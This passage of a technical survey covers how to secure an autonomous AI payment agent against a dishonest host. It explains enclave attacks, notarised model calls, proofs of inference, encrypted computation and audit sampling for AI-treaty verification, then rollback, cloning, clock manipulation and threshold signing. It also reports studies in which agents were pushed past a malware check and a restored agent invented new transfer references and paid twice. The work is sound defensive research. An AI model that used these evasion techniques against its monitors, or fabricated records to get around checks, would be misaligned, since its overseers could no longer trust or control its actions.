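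The researchers have the stronger argument when the operator is the suspected attacker, because excluding physical attacks is reasonable only if someone the customer trusts is guarding the machine. If the fund's server is in the firm's own office, the engineer can administer it and open it, and so can mount every attack in this section. If it is in a cloud provider's data centre and the engineer works for the firm, the engineer has no physical access, and DDRop requires an accomplice on the provider's staff. If the provider itself is the threat, it has both administrative and physical access, and the enclave gives much less protection than its marketing implies.

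Firmware fixes for the software attacks also have limits. StackWarp stayed secret for almost ten months after the researchers reported it, and Fabricked for about eight. During that time, customers could not know about the flaws, and anyone else who had found them could use them. The fix may also have to be installed by the attacker, since the host administrator controls the BIOS. This is another reason for the fund's key server to refuse machines with outdated firmware.

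### Integrity trees, location checks and guards

Both weaknesses in memory encryption have a known technical solution. The processor gives each block of memory a version number n, which increases with every write, and includes it in both the encryption and the tag:

c = E( K, a, n, x ), tag = MAC( K, a, n, c ).

The same data now encrypts differently each time, so a dictionary of ciphertexts is useless. An old block also fails the check because its tag does not match the current version number.

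There are too many version numbers to fit on the chip, and if they are kept in main memory, an interposer could restore an old number along with the old block. An integrity tree solves this by giving each group of version numbers its own version number, and repeating the process until one number is left. That number stays on the chip, where the interposer cannot reach it.

The tree needs more levels as the amount of protected memory grows. If each block is 64 bytes and each group covers eight blocks or eight smaller groups, protecting 512 megabytes takes eight levels and a terabyte takes twelve. If each group's numbers fill one block, the tree adds about a seventh to the memory in use. Reading one block can require checking every level, although the processor can save time by caching the numbers it uses most.

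Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, had this kind of protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped the protection on servers so that SGX could cover a terabyte. The fund's rules and signing code would easily fit in 512 megabytes, but most language models would not. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on current processors, so customers would have to wait for new hardware.

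Until then, a verifier can at least check whose machine it is dealing with. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation issue a signed certificate for the identification number of each processor it guards. The verifier compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from another machine fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel's processors.

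Intel and AMD offer similar features. AMD's is meant for cloud providers, and Intel's lets owners sign for their servers. An earlier proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, relies on a separate security chip or a virtual version of one, and Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for it. Sakurai works for a confidential computing company, but a simple list of processors has a clear advantage. If the fund's key server accepts only one processor, N in the formula above falls from 10,000 to 1, and the thief has to attack that particular machine.

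The "location check" certificate proves only that an organisation has registered the processor. The verifier has to trust the organisation to know where the processor is and who can reach it. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. A dishonest technician in a registered data centre can still fit an interposer, and a machine whose key someone extracted before delivery would pass unless the new owner resets it first.

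Someone therefore has to guard the server, and DDRop shows that the guarding must be strict. Cameras and locked racks are of little use if a contractor can spend a few minutes alone with an open machine. The server has to be guarded during delivery and repairs as well as daily operation, and this works best if the people who can open it do not also administer it.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Access and cost | Assumption that failed | Result | Vendor's answer |
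|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Hypervisor, with two streams per core | The host cannot alter a protected program's stack pointer | Private key, login without password, code in the kernel | AMD microcode patches |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | The security processor's writes reach main memory | Reading and changing memory, forged attestation | AMD patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
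| Staleus (2026) | Hypervisor | The security processor reads current data | Reading and changing memory of an attested machine | AMD acknowledged the flaw |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | Passing the start-up checks means the table is complete | Reading and changing memory, forged attestation | AMD firmware from August, the rest planned for December |
| SKYFALL (November 2026) | Hypervisor | No protected data stays in the cache after a failed start | Register values, a disk key in a modified test machine | AMD microcode from August, the rest planned for November |
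| TDXRay (May 2026) | Hypervisor | Memory access patterns reveal nothing important | Users' prompts to a language model | Intel says software in the enclave can prevent it |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer on DDR4, about $50 | Each address leads to its own memory cell | Reading and changing SGX memory, false AMD attestation | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4, about $1,000 | Ciphertext reveals nothing about the data | Forged SGX attestation | Out of scope |
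| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Interposer on DDR5, under $1,000, and host software | Ciphertext reveals nothing about the data | Intel attestation keys, AMD signing keys, false GPU claims | Out of scope |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Interposer on DDR5, under $200, and host software | Data that decrypts correctly is current | Reading TDX memory, forged TDX attestation | Existing policies exclude physical attacks |
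| Diversion of attested TLS (2026) | The network and one attestation key from any machine | A valid report comes from the intended server | Confidential data sent to the attacker | Depends on each product; the flaw is in the protocol |

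## Proofs and encrypted computation that do not trust the host

A technician can tamper with some secure processors using $159 of parts, so relying on one to protect a $10 million fund is risky. Some cryptographic methods need no secure hardware on the host. They let an outsider check the host's answers or prevent the host from reading the data, but few do both.

### VET and host-independent autonomy

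In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) treat the host as the main attacker. The host may replace the model, change the agent's inputs, invent or withhold outputs, or show only the ones it likes. They assume it cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services the agent uses. As evidence that the threat is real, they cite developers who impersonated their own "autonomous" agents for financial gain.

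Grigor and colleagues distinguish authentication from host-independent autonomy. Authentication, which VET achieves, means that a verifier can check that an output came from the declared agent, whoever runs the machine. Host-independent autonomy also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions through timing, suppression or side channels. They call this second goal "aspirational" and leave it to future work.

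To authenticate an output, the verifier needs a description of the agent. VET provides one in an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools and specifies how to check the output of each. The sample document, for a trading bot, names the model (GPT-4o) and includes the web address that serves it, a public key for checking the replies, and hashes of the small programs that write the requests and read the replies. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so changing the model or request template changes the identifier.

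Many agents reach their model over a web connection to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. TLS protects the connection with keys that both ends share, so the host could forge the server's side of a saved transcript and a third party could not tell. VET therefore adds a notary, an independent party that performs the client's half of TLS jointly with the host. Neither can complete the session alone, and only the host sees the text. The notary signs a fingerprint of the conversation, and the host can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as its password for the service.

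### One payment with a notarised connection

Suppose the fund's agent uses a Claude model through Anthropic's servers, and the $80,000 invoice arrives. A program on the host puts the invoice into the request template. The host and the notary open the connection together, the model proposes to pay, and the notary signs the transcript. The host then sends the bank a payment order with the transcript and the identity document.

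The bank hashes the document and checks that the result matches the identifier the firm registered. It checks the notary's signature and confirms that the reply came from Anthropic's server and that the request fits the template. It also checks that the payee and amount in the order match those in the reply. The engineer can no longer invent a reply, use another company's model, or change the payee afterwards.

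But the transcript does not show that the invoice is real. If the engineer forges one, the model may propose to pay it, and the proof will still be valid. If the invoice is on the supplier's website, the host can notarise that connection too, but if it was emailed, there may be nothing to notarise. The $50,000 rule also runs on the host, so it needs its own proof unless the bank checks the officers' signatures itself.

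VET does not guarantee freshness, so the engineer could reuse last month's proof of a genuine payment to support a second payment, unless the bank keeps a list of used proofs. A language model's replies also vary, so the engineer could ask 20 times and submit the most convenient answer. The proofs help only if the bank refuses orders without one, because otherwise the engineer can use the copied signing key.

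*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes moving that refusal into a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers run jointly. The contract holds the money and pays only if the request has a mandate signed by the owner or fits a rule such as a daily limit. It also keeps the running total itself, so restoring old files on the host does not reset the budget. The paper gives a security argument for the design but no measurements.

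Notarising is fast enough for the fund. A short exchange with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and 2.5 seconds with a notary. Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically under three times the direct call, but that holds mainly for short conversations. The overhead grows because each request resends everything said so far. By the 32nd message, four of the five models they tested were above three times, and the fastest model was at 7.9 times. They suggest summarising older messages to limit this growth. Their trading agent, VeriTrade, took 5.8 seconds per authenticated decision.

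The firm has to trust the notary, because anyone with the notary's signing key can certify conversations that never happened. Several organisations could share the role, or the notary could run in an enclave, which added about 12% to the total time. VET can combine different kinds of proof, but an attacker who can defeat any one of them can defeat the combination. For example, VeriTrade gets its market prices through an enclave, so someone who broke the enclave could feed it false prices even if the model's replies were authentic.

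The firm also has to trust Anthropic, since the notary can establish which server replied but not which model the server ran.

### Proofs of model inference

A cryptographic proof can establish which model ran. In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the prover wants to show that

y = F( W, x, r ),

where y is the reply, W the model's weights, x the prompt, and r a random seed that the prover did not choose. The prover first publishes a commitment to W, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. With each reply it sends a proof that weights matching the commitment produce y from x and r. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without needing the weights or a trusted chip. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

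Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) identify three building blocks in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The prover commits to the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. A lookup argument handles functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. A procedure called sumcheck handles the matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's computation.

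Sumcheck lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that

Σ g( x₁, …, xₙ ) = v,

where g is a polynomial and the sum covers all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X), which is supposed to be the same sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, picks a random number r₁, and asks the prover to show that the remaining sum equals g₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end the verifier needs the value of g at only one random point, which it checks with the help of the commitments.

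If v is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in any round a false polynomial matches the correct one at the verifier's random point with probability at most d/q, where q is the number of values the verifier can choose from (about 2¹²⁴ in Sable). In practice, the prover computes each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so that anyone can check the finished proof.

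These proofs need exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its results, and the rounding can change with the hardware and how the server groups requests. Solberg therefore requires the server to run a version of the model that uses only integers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

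Proving has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate assumed a new proof for every token, but several newer systems prove the whole sequence at once. The figures below for Sable come from Solberg, and those for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Xia and colleagues collected the rest.

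| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | One H100 GPU | 110 |

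Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence, 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. FlashProve's overhead was 72 times ordinary serving, and 94 times under the heaviest load. A fund that makes a few payments a day could afford either system, but a company that serves millions of users would need dozens of times as many GPUs to prove every reply.

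Comparing the systems by speed misses differences in what they prove. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect a router that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the reply on its way out. Its proofs are about 19 megabytes and do not reveal the weights. But according to Solberg, who built a competing system, each proof by default checks only one token, the model's first choice after the given text. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the host cuts short passes as complete.

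Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. The proof is larger, at 135 mebibytes, and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the special integer model and prove replies from ordinary servers, with their usual number formats and random sampling. So far this works on small models. A proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time.

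The verifier must also trust the software that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to Pogorelec, however, they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

If the fund's model ran on the engineer's server, a proof like Sable's would expose a substitute model, but only if the bank or an auditor checked the proof. If the model ran at Anthropic, Anthropic would have to produce the proof. In both cases, a zero-knowledge proof hides the prompt, the reply and the weights from the verifier, but the machine that produces the proof still has access to them.

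### Computing on data the host cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption hides the data from the host. The client encrypts a prompt x and sends it to the host, which runs the model f on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted reply. Only the client has the decryption key. The scheme guarantees that

Decrypt( Evaluate( f, Encrypt(x) ) ) = f(x).

The host sees the size of the ciphertexts, the time of each request and, usually, the model's weights, but not the prompt, the intermediate results or the reply. Systems for language models often use a scheme called CKKS, which packs many numbers into one ciphertext and computes approximate results (*TurboFHE*, 2026).

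The host can still return a wrong answer. If it runs a different model g that needs less compute, the client decrypts g(x) and sees no sign of the substitution. Xia and colleagues likewise treat private inference as a matter of confidentiality, not verifiability. A client who wants both could ask for a proof that the host did the encrypted computation correctly, but this would add the computing overhead of the proof to that of the encryption.

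Encrypted inference is also very slow. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) generates a token from Llama-3-8B in just under 100 seconds on a GPU, so a 100-token reply takes up to 2.8 hours. On ordinary processors, it is 67 times faster than THOR, a system published in 2025. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Themis, an open-source system, to run a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of the same model on one H100. More GPUs do not always help. *TurboFHE* reports that an earlier system was slower on eight GPUs than on four because the connections between them were too slow.

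Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several hosts instead. To share the number 80,000 between two hosts, the client could give one the random number 731,204 and the other 348,796. The shares add up to 1,080,000, which becomes 80,000 after dropping the millions. Each share on its own is random, so neither host can work out the original number from its share. The hosts can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

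A host learns nothing about the data unless it colludes with the others, but in the basic protocols it can falsify the result. If the second host adds 1,000 to its share, the client will reconstruct 81,000 instead of 80,000. Stronger protocols detect this but require more computation and communication.

A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation both add large overheads, and that most of the overhead in multi-party computation is communication. Multi-party computation is practical for smaller tasks. For example, VET's notarised connection is a computation between two parties, and it added about 0.7 seconds to the first message for Claude Haiku 4.5.

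Pal and colleagues also propose using privacy methods to make checking less work. In principle, a client could check the host by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. If the host cannot read the requests, it cannot pick out those questions and answer only them honestly.

Encryption helps if the firm wants to hide its invoices from the company that runs the model, but it helps less against the fund's own engineer. The agent eventually has to send the bank a readable payment order, so something has to decrypt the model's reply. If the decryption key is on the engineer's server, the engineer can use it, so the firm would have to keep the key elsewhere, such as on an officer's phone.

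### Checking by recomputation

A verifier can also repeat the computation on another machine that it trusts and compare the results. This requires the model and the inputs, but no elaborate cryptography. An outside auditor could rerun all of the fund's decisions, because there are only a few a day.

Rounding can also give an honest host and an honest auditor slightly different numbers, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change the rest of the reply. One solution is to fix the order of every operation. A system called Verde did this and got identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU. *DiFR* instead checks replies despite the variation, which requires a rule for separating harmless differences from cheating.

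Checking everything takes too much computation for a large service, so some methods check only a sample, which means the client may miss an error. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to every intermediate value of a calculation and then reveals only the sampled parts. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same type of model, Llama-2-7B.

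*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies sampling to a host that may be a state. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, considers a treaty between rival countries that limits how each may use AI. The host, or prover, could be a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The verifier is a rival government, which might use inspections to steal secrets.

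Cankaya proposes attaching simple devices called network taps to the data centre's cables. Each tap hashes all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the record of the traffic but cannot change it unnoticed, because the verifier has the hashes.

The verifier then picks hashes at random. For each one, the prover brings the original data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hash, reruns the model and checks whether the treaty allowed the task. The fast AI chips that rerun the model never receive the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised chip cannot copy it. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

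If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the prover has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause could be cheating, a wrong description of the task or a technical fault. Cankaya regards this ambiguity as a serious problem. A state could pass off cheating as a malfunction, but if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the treaty would soon collapse.

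Let p be the probability that the verifier samples any given record, and suppose the prover has falsified k records. Each false record escapes with probability 1 − p. If the verifier samples each one independently, all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An auditor who checks a random 1% of records has a 1% chance of catching a single false record, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 299. A state that secretly runs a forbidden model thousands of times is therefore almost certain to be caught, but the fund's engineer needs only one false payment and would escape 99 times out of 100. The auditor should check every large payment and sample only the small ones.

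The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes a false record. If a rerun does so only half the time, p/2 replaces p, and the chance of detecting at least one of 299 false records falls to about 78%. The formula also requires records to be sampled independently. If the verifier samples whole hours of traffic and the prover puts all its false records in one hour, the chance of detection is p, however many records are false.

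The formula also covers only work that leaves a record. A state could use a hidden cable or servers without taps, so Cankaya's design depends on guards, inspections and sensors around the building. Cankaya also considers filling a server's spare memory with random data and demanding pieces of it at short notice, which would leave no room for a secret task.

Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya aims for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The fallback plan is to replace the isolated room with zero-knowledge proofs if these become efficient enough. Enclaves are not central to the design, because Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chipmakers to resist foreign governments or their own.

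### Guarantees, costs and remaining trust

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notarised connection (VET) | The named service gave this reply to this request | 1.2 to 1.8 times a direct call for the first message, 1.9 to 7.9 times for the 32nd | The notary, and the service's choice of model |
| Proof of inference | The committed model produced the output that the proof covers | 41 to 50 times normal inference for Sable, 72 to 94 for FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking software |
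| Homomorphic encryption | The host cannot read the prompt or the reply | Up to 100 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model | The host to compute correctly, and whoever has the decryption key |
| Multi-party computation | No single host can read the data | Large for language models, mostly communication | The hosts not to collude and, in basic versions, to follow the protocol |
| Recomputing random samples | Repeated cheating is likely to come to light | Under 10% of the monitored hardware, as a target | The machines that recompute, and the guards who ensure that the records are complete |

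With all of these methods, the host still decides whether and when the agent runs, and whether its output reaches anyone. Unless the inputs have their own proofs, the host also decides what the agent sees. The engineer might be unable to forge the model's decision on an invoice, but could keep the invoice from the agent until the payment was overdue, and a verifier would find no false output.

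## Shutdown, rollback and false inputs, and dividing control among hosts

Suppose the fund's enclave has no flaws, so the engineer cannot read its memory, change its rules or forge its reports. The engineer still decides when it runs, which saved files it gets back after a restart, how many copies exist and which messages reach it.

Suppose the agent also has a rule that it may pay out at most $200,000 a day. The engineer sends it invoices from a company the engineer owns, each for $50,000, which is small enough to need no human approval. If the daily limit holds, emptying the $10 million fund takes 50 days, and someone will probably notice before then.

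### Stopping or delaying the agent

Cryptography cannot force a machine to run a program. Because a dishonest cloud provider can refuse to run the customer's code, *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) relies on an honest provider to maintain liveness in its own interest.

A delay can be more useful to a thief than a shutdown. Grigor and colleagues assume that a host can hold back or reorder an agent's outputs. If the fund's agent orders a sale, the engineer could hold the order until the price fell, and its signature would still be valid. An expiry time in each order limits the delay if the agent's clock is right. The agent can also send the auditor a signed message every minute. If the messages stop, the auditor knows that the agent has stopped or lost its connection, but not whether the cause was an attack or a power cut.

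### Restoring an old state

By noon the agent has paid four invoices and reached its daily limit. The engineer cuts the power, restores the encrypted file the agent saved at midnight, and restarts the enclave. The file decrypts correctly and records no spending for today, so the agent pays four more invoices, and fifty rounds of this would empty the fund.

An enclave provides protection only while it is running, as Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman point out in *TEE Is Not a Healer*. A running agent can keep a fingerprint of its files in protected memory and notice if the host swaps a file. But a crash erases that memory, and *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that the restarted program cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash.

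They also describe an attack that needs no old files. If a program acts before it records the action, an attacker can crash it in between, leaving the action unrecorded. The fund's agent should therefore save its new spending total before it releases a signed payment order. A crash between the two steps then uses up some of the day's allowance but loses no money.

Many agents can be rolled back without root access, because developers build in a rewind function so that the agent can recover from mistakes. Rewinding the agent does not reverse bank transfers it has already made. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, a coding agent, running a Qwen model and connected to a simulated bank. The bank rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already received, but the model made up a new number after each restore. The bank paid twice in all ten trials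 with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to its state just after a manager had approved an action, then used the approval for something else. The attack worked both times when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. They proposed a filter that compares each new request with a record of earlier ones, but had not yet built it.

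In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in five agent systems. They caused a double payment in LangGraph, a widely used framework. In Hermes and Cline, they got an agent past a malware check and made an agent forward mail without permission. Few researchers have worked on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

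### Counters that only go up

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can increase but never decrease. Each time the agent saves its state, it advances the counter and writes the new value into the file. At noon the counter is at 4, so the agent refuses to start from the midnight file, which contains a 0.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) cites measurements showing that the counters in Intel's SGX can be incremented 4 to 17 times a second. *CRISP* (2024) says the counters in TPM security chips are also slow and wear out fairly quickly, and prefers those in a type of flash memory. Speed and wear hardly matter to a fund that makes a few payments a day, but availability does. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that cloud customers using SGX have no hardware counters at all.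 Each counter is also tied to one machine, so moving the agent to another requires help from a trusted party, according to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017).

If the power fails after the counter advances but before the agent saves its file, the file will be one step behind the counter. The agent will treat this as a rollback and won't start until someone intervenes.

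Other machines can keep the record instead. In Nimble, the agent sends a fingerprint of each new state to a ledger. Small programs called endorsers, running in enclaves on several machines, store the latest entry. When the agent restarts, it sends them a fresh nonce, as the key server does in attestation, and enough of them must sign it together with the latest entry. The endorsers have no function for reverting to an earlier entry. Because the ledger holds a fingerprint of the state and not only a count, the agent can also safely finish a save that a crash interrupted. Writing an entry took about 3 milliseconds with the fastest storage and 30 with Microsoft's Azure tables.

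However, the endorsers' enclaves must remain secure, and Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. *No Forking Way* (2023) notes that an attacker can split some counter services during setup, leaving two groups that each keep a valid count.

A counter or a fingerprint can detect a rollback but cannot restore the missing data, so the engineer can still stop the agent by destroying the latest file. Rollbaccine copies disk writes to other machines so that the agent can recover, and it needs no changes to the application. It slowed most test workloads by 19% or less, but cut the throughput of a simulated mail server, which constantly forces data to disk, by 71%.

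Sometimes the firm itself needs to restore an earlier state of the agent, for example after a faulty update corrupts its files. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that strict rollback protection blocks this too, and propose allowing rollbacks that a written policy authorises. The fund's policy could allow rollback of the agent's settings but never of its spending total.

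### Running two copies

The engineer can start two enclaves from the current state instead of restoring an old one. Both run the approved code, so both can pass attestation and get the signing key. The engineer sends half the invoices to each, and each pays out $200,000.

A counter does not necessarily prevent cloning. If the agent reads it only at start-up, two copies that start together will see the same value and both continue. The agent has to advance the counter before every payment, so that the second copy finds an unexpected value and stops. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used counters that protected them against rollback, and seven others saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back.

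CloneBuster is a tool that lets an enclave detect copies of itself on the same processor. The copies compete for the same small part of the processor's cache, which makes their memory accesses measurably slower. The tool was highly accurate even with other programs running, but it would miss a copy on a different machine, because that copy would not share the cache.

Cloning also lets the host pick the answer it prefers from several random ones, even when the model runs in an enclave, as Wilde, Gruel and colleagues point out in *The Forking Way* (2024). Suppose the model would approve a suspicious invoice 5% of the time. With 20 copies, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the enclave will sign that answer as genuine. The fund needs someone outside the host to accept only the first decision on each invoice.

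Wilde and colleagues found cloning flaws in three working blockchain networks that rely on enclaves. On one of them, Phala, an attacker could run two copies of a contract and choose which one answered a customer, even if that copy's records were out of date.

The simplest way to protect the fund against both rollback and cloning is to have the bank keep the running total and enforce the daily limit, as the smart contract does in Acharya's design. This works only for rules that the bank understands and actions that go through it.

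### False inputs and the clock

If a source signs its data, an enclave can reject forgeries, but the signed data may still be false. For prices, the fund's agent could take the median of three sources, so that one false price cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. The agent must then refuse to trade when it receives fewer than three prices, so the host can also stop it from trading by blocking one source.

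Old data can have a valid signature too. When the agent asks the bank for a balance, it can include a nonce for the bank to sign with its answer. A public price feed sends everyone the same message, so it can't include the agent's nonce. The agent has to check the message's timestamp instead, which requires a clock it can trust.

The daily limit also depends on the clock. If the engineer can move the agent's clock forward by a day, the limit resets without a rollback. A slow clock would keep approvals valid after they should have expired.

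*SoK* (2025), a review of how far digital clocks can be trusted, explains that an enclave often reaches its timers and the network through the untrusted operating system. Intel withdrew SGX's trusted time function in 2020. Newer SGX processors let an enclave read the processor's tick counter directly, but the host can interrupt the enclave and change the counter in the meantime. TDX and SEV-SNP protect the counter from the hypervisor. The counter measures only elapsed time, so the agent still needs another source for the date.

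Asking several machines for the time can make things worse if the rule for combining their answers is bad. In the Triad protocol, enclaves on different hosts share the time, and each adopts any clock that is ahead of its own. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) describes an attack that made one host's clock run fast by delaying selected messages from the time server. The honest machines then jumped ahead to match it and passed the error on to others.

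In a successor, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, changed the rule. An enclave sets its clock only from the time server and uses the other enclaves to check it. If too few of them agree, it stops giving out the time. The host can still delay messages. In the standard method, the enclave calculates its clock's error as

θ = ( (T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄) ) / 2,

where it sends the request at T₁ and receives the reply at T₄ by its own clock, and the server receives the request at T₂ and answers at T₃ by the server's. If the host delays only the reply by ten seconds, the result is wrong by five. This could matter to a trader, but the fund's daily limit would survive it.

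### Agreement among several hosts

The firm could also run the agent's rules and records on several hosts with different administrators. If one host stops, the others continue. If one restores an old spending total, the others still have the current one.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, showed how to do this efficiently when some hosts may behave arbitrarily, including lying and colluding. One host proposes a position for each request in a common sequence. The hosts exchange messages until enough have confirmed the same position, then each carries out the request and answers. To tolerate f bad hosts, the system needs

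n = 3f + 1

hosts in total. The system has to be able to act after n − f answers, because the f bad hosts may never reply. But the silent hosts may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the answers received come from bad hosts. The honest answers, n − 2f, must outnumber these f, so n must be greater than 3f. Tolerating one bad host therefore takes four hosts, and tolerating two takes seven. Five hosts tolerate only one.

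The result assumes that the attacker cannot break the cryptography and that no more than f hosts are bad at once. Under these conditions the honest hosts never disagree, however slow the network is. To keep making progress, the system also needs messages to arrive eventually, so an attacker who can block the network indefinitely can still stop it.

Enclaves reduce the number of hosts needed to tolerate f bad ones to 2f + 1, as Bettinger and colleagues assume for TriHaRd, because a host cannot make an intact enclave send conflicting messages to different hosts. A group of five hosts could then tolerate two bad ones, but only while the enclaves remain intact.

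### Splitting the signing key

Agreement on the records does not protect the key if each host has a copy. A threshold signature solves this by giving each host a share of the key and requiring a set number of hosts to take part in each signature.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and the threshold is three. The firm picks a random curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²,

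and gives host 1 the value f(1) = 12, host 2 the value 23, host 3 the value 40, and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key. With two points, a curve exists for every possible key, so two hosts together learn nothing. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime.

The hosts never need to put the key back together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method in which each participating host first commits to fresh random values and then computes its part of the signature. A coordinator combines the parts into one signature that looks like a single signer's. One version works with Ed25519, the signature scheme in Microsoft's toolkit, so the fund's bank would not have to change anything. The specification leaves open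 how to create the shares, but describes one option: a trusted dealer makes the key and hands out the shares. The firm would have to be sure that the dealer kept no copy of the key.

Each host must check the payment rules itself before it signs. If all five sign whatever the coordinator sends, an engineer who controls the coordinator controls the fund.

Even then, requiring signatures from three of the five hosts does not enforce the daily limit. Suppose $50,000 of the limit is left and the engineer controls one host and the network. The engineer shows two honest hosts one $50,000 invoice and the other two a different one, and the dishonest host signs both. Each payment gets three signatures, and the fund pays $100,000. To prevent this, the hosts must agree on the order of payments before signing, or the bank must require four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three of the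 five hosts, so an honest host would see both payments and refuse the second.

### Why shared flaws dominate

Suppose each of the five hosts has an independent 5% chance of falling to an attacker during the year. With a threshold of three, the attacker gets the key if at least three fall:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single host. A higher threshold makes theft harder but also makes it easier to block payments. The table uses the same 5% for the chance that an attacker can make a host refuse to sign.

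| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that the attacker can sign | Hosts needed to block payments | Chance that the attacker can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 23% |

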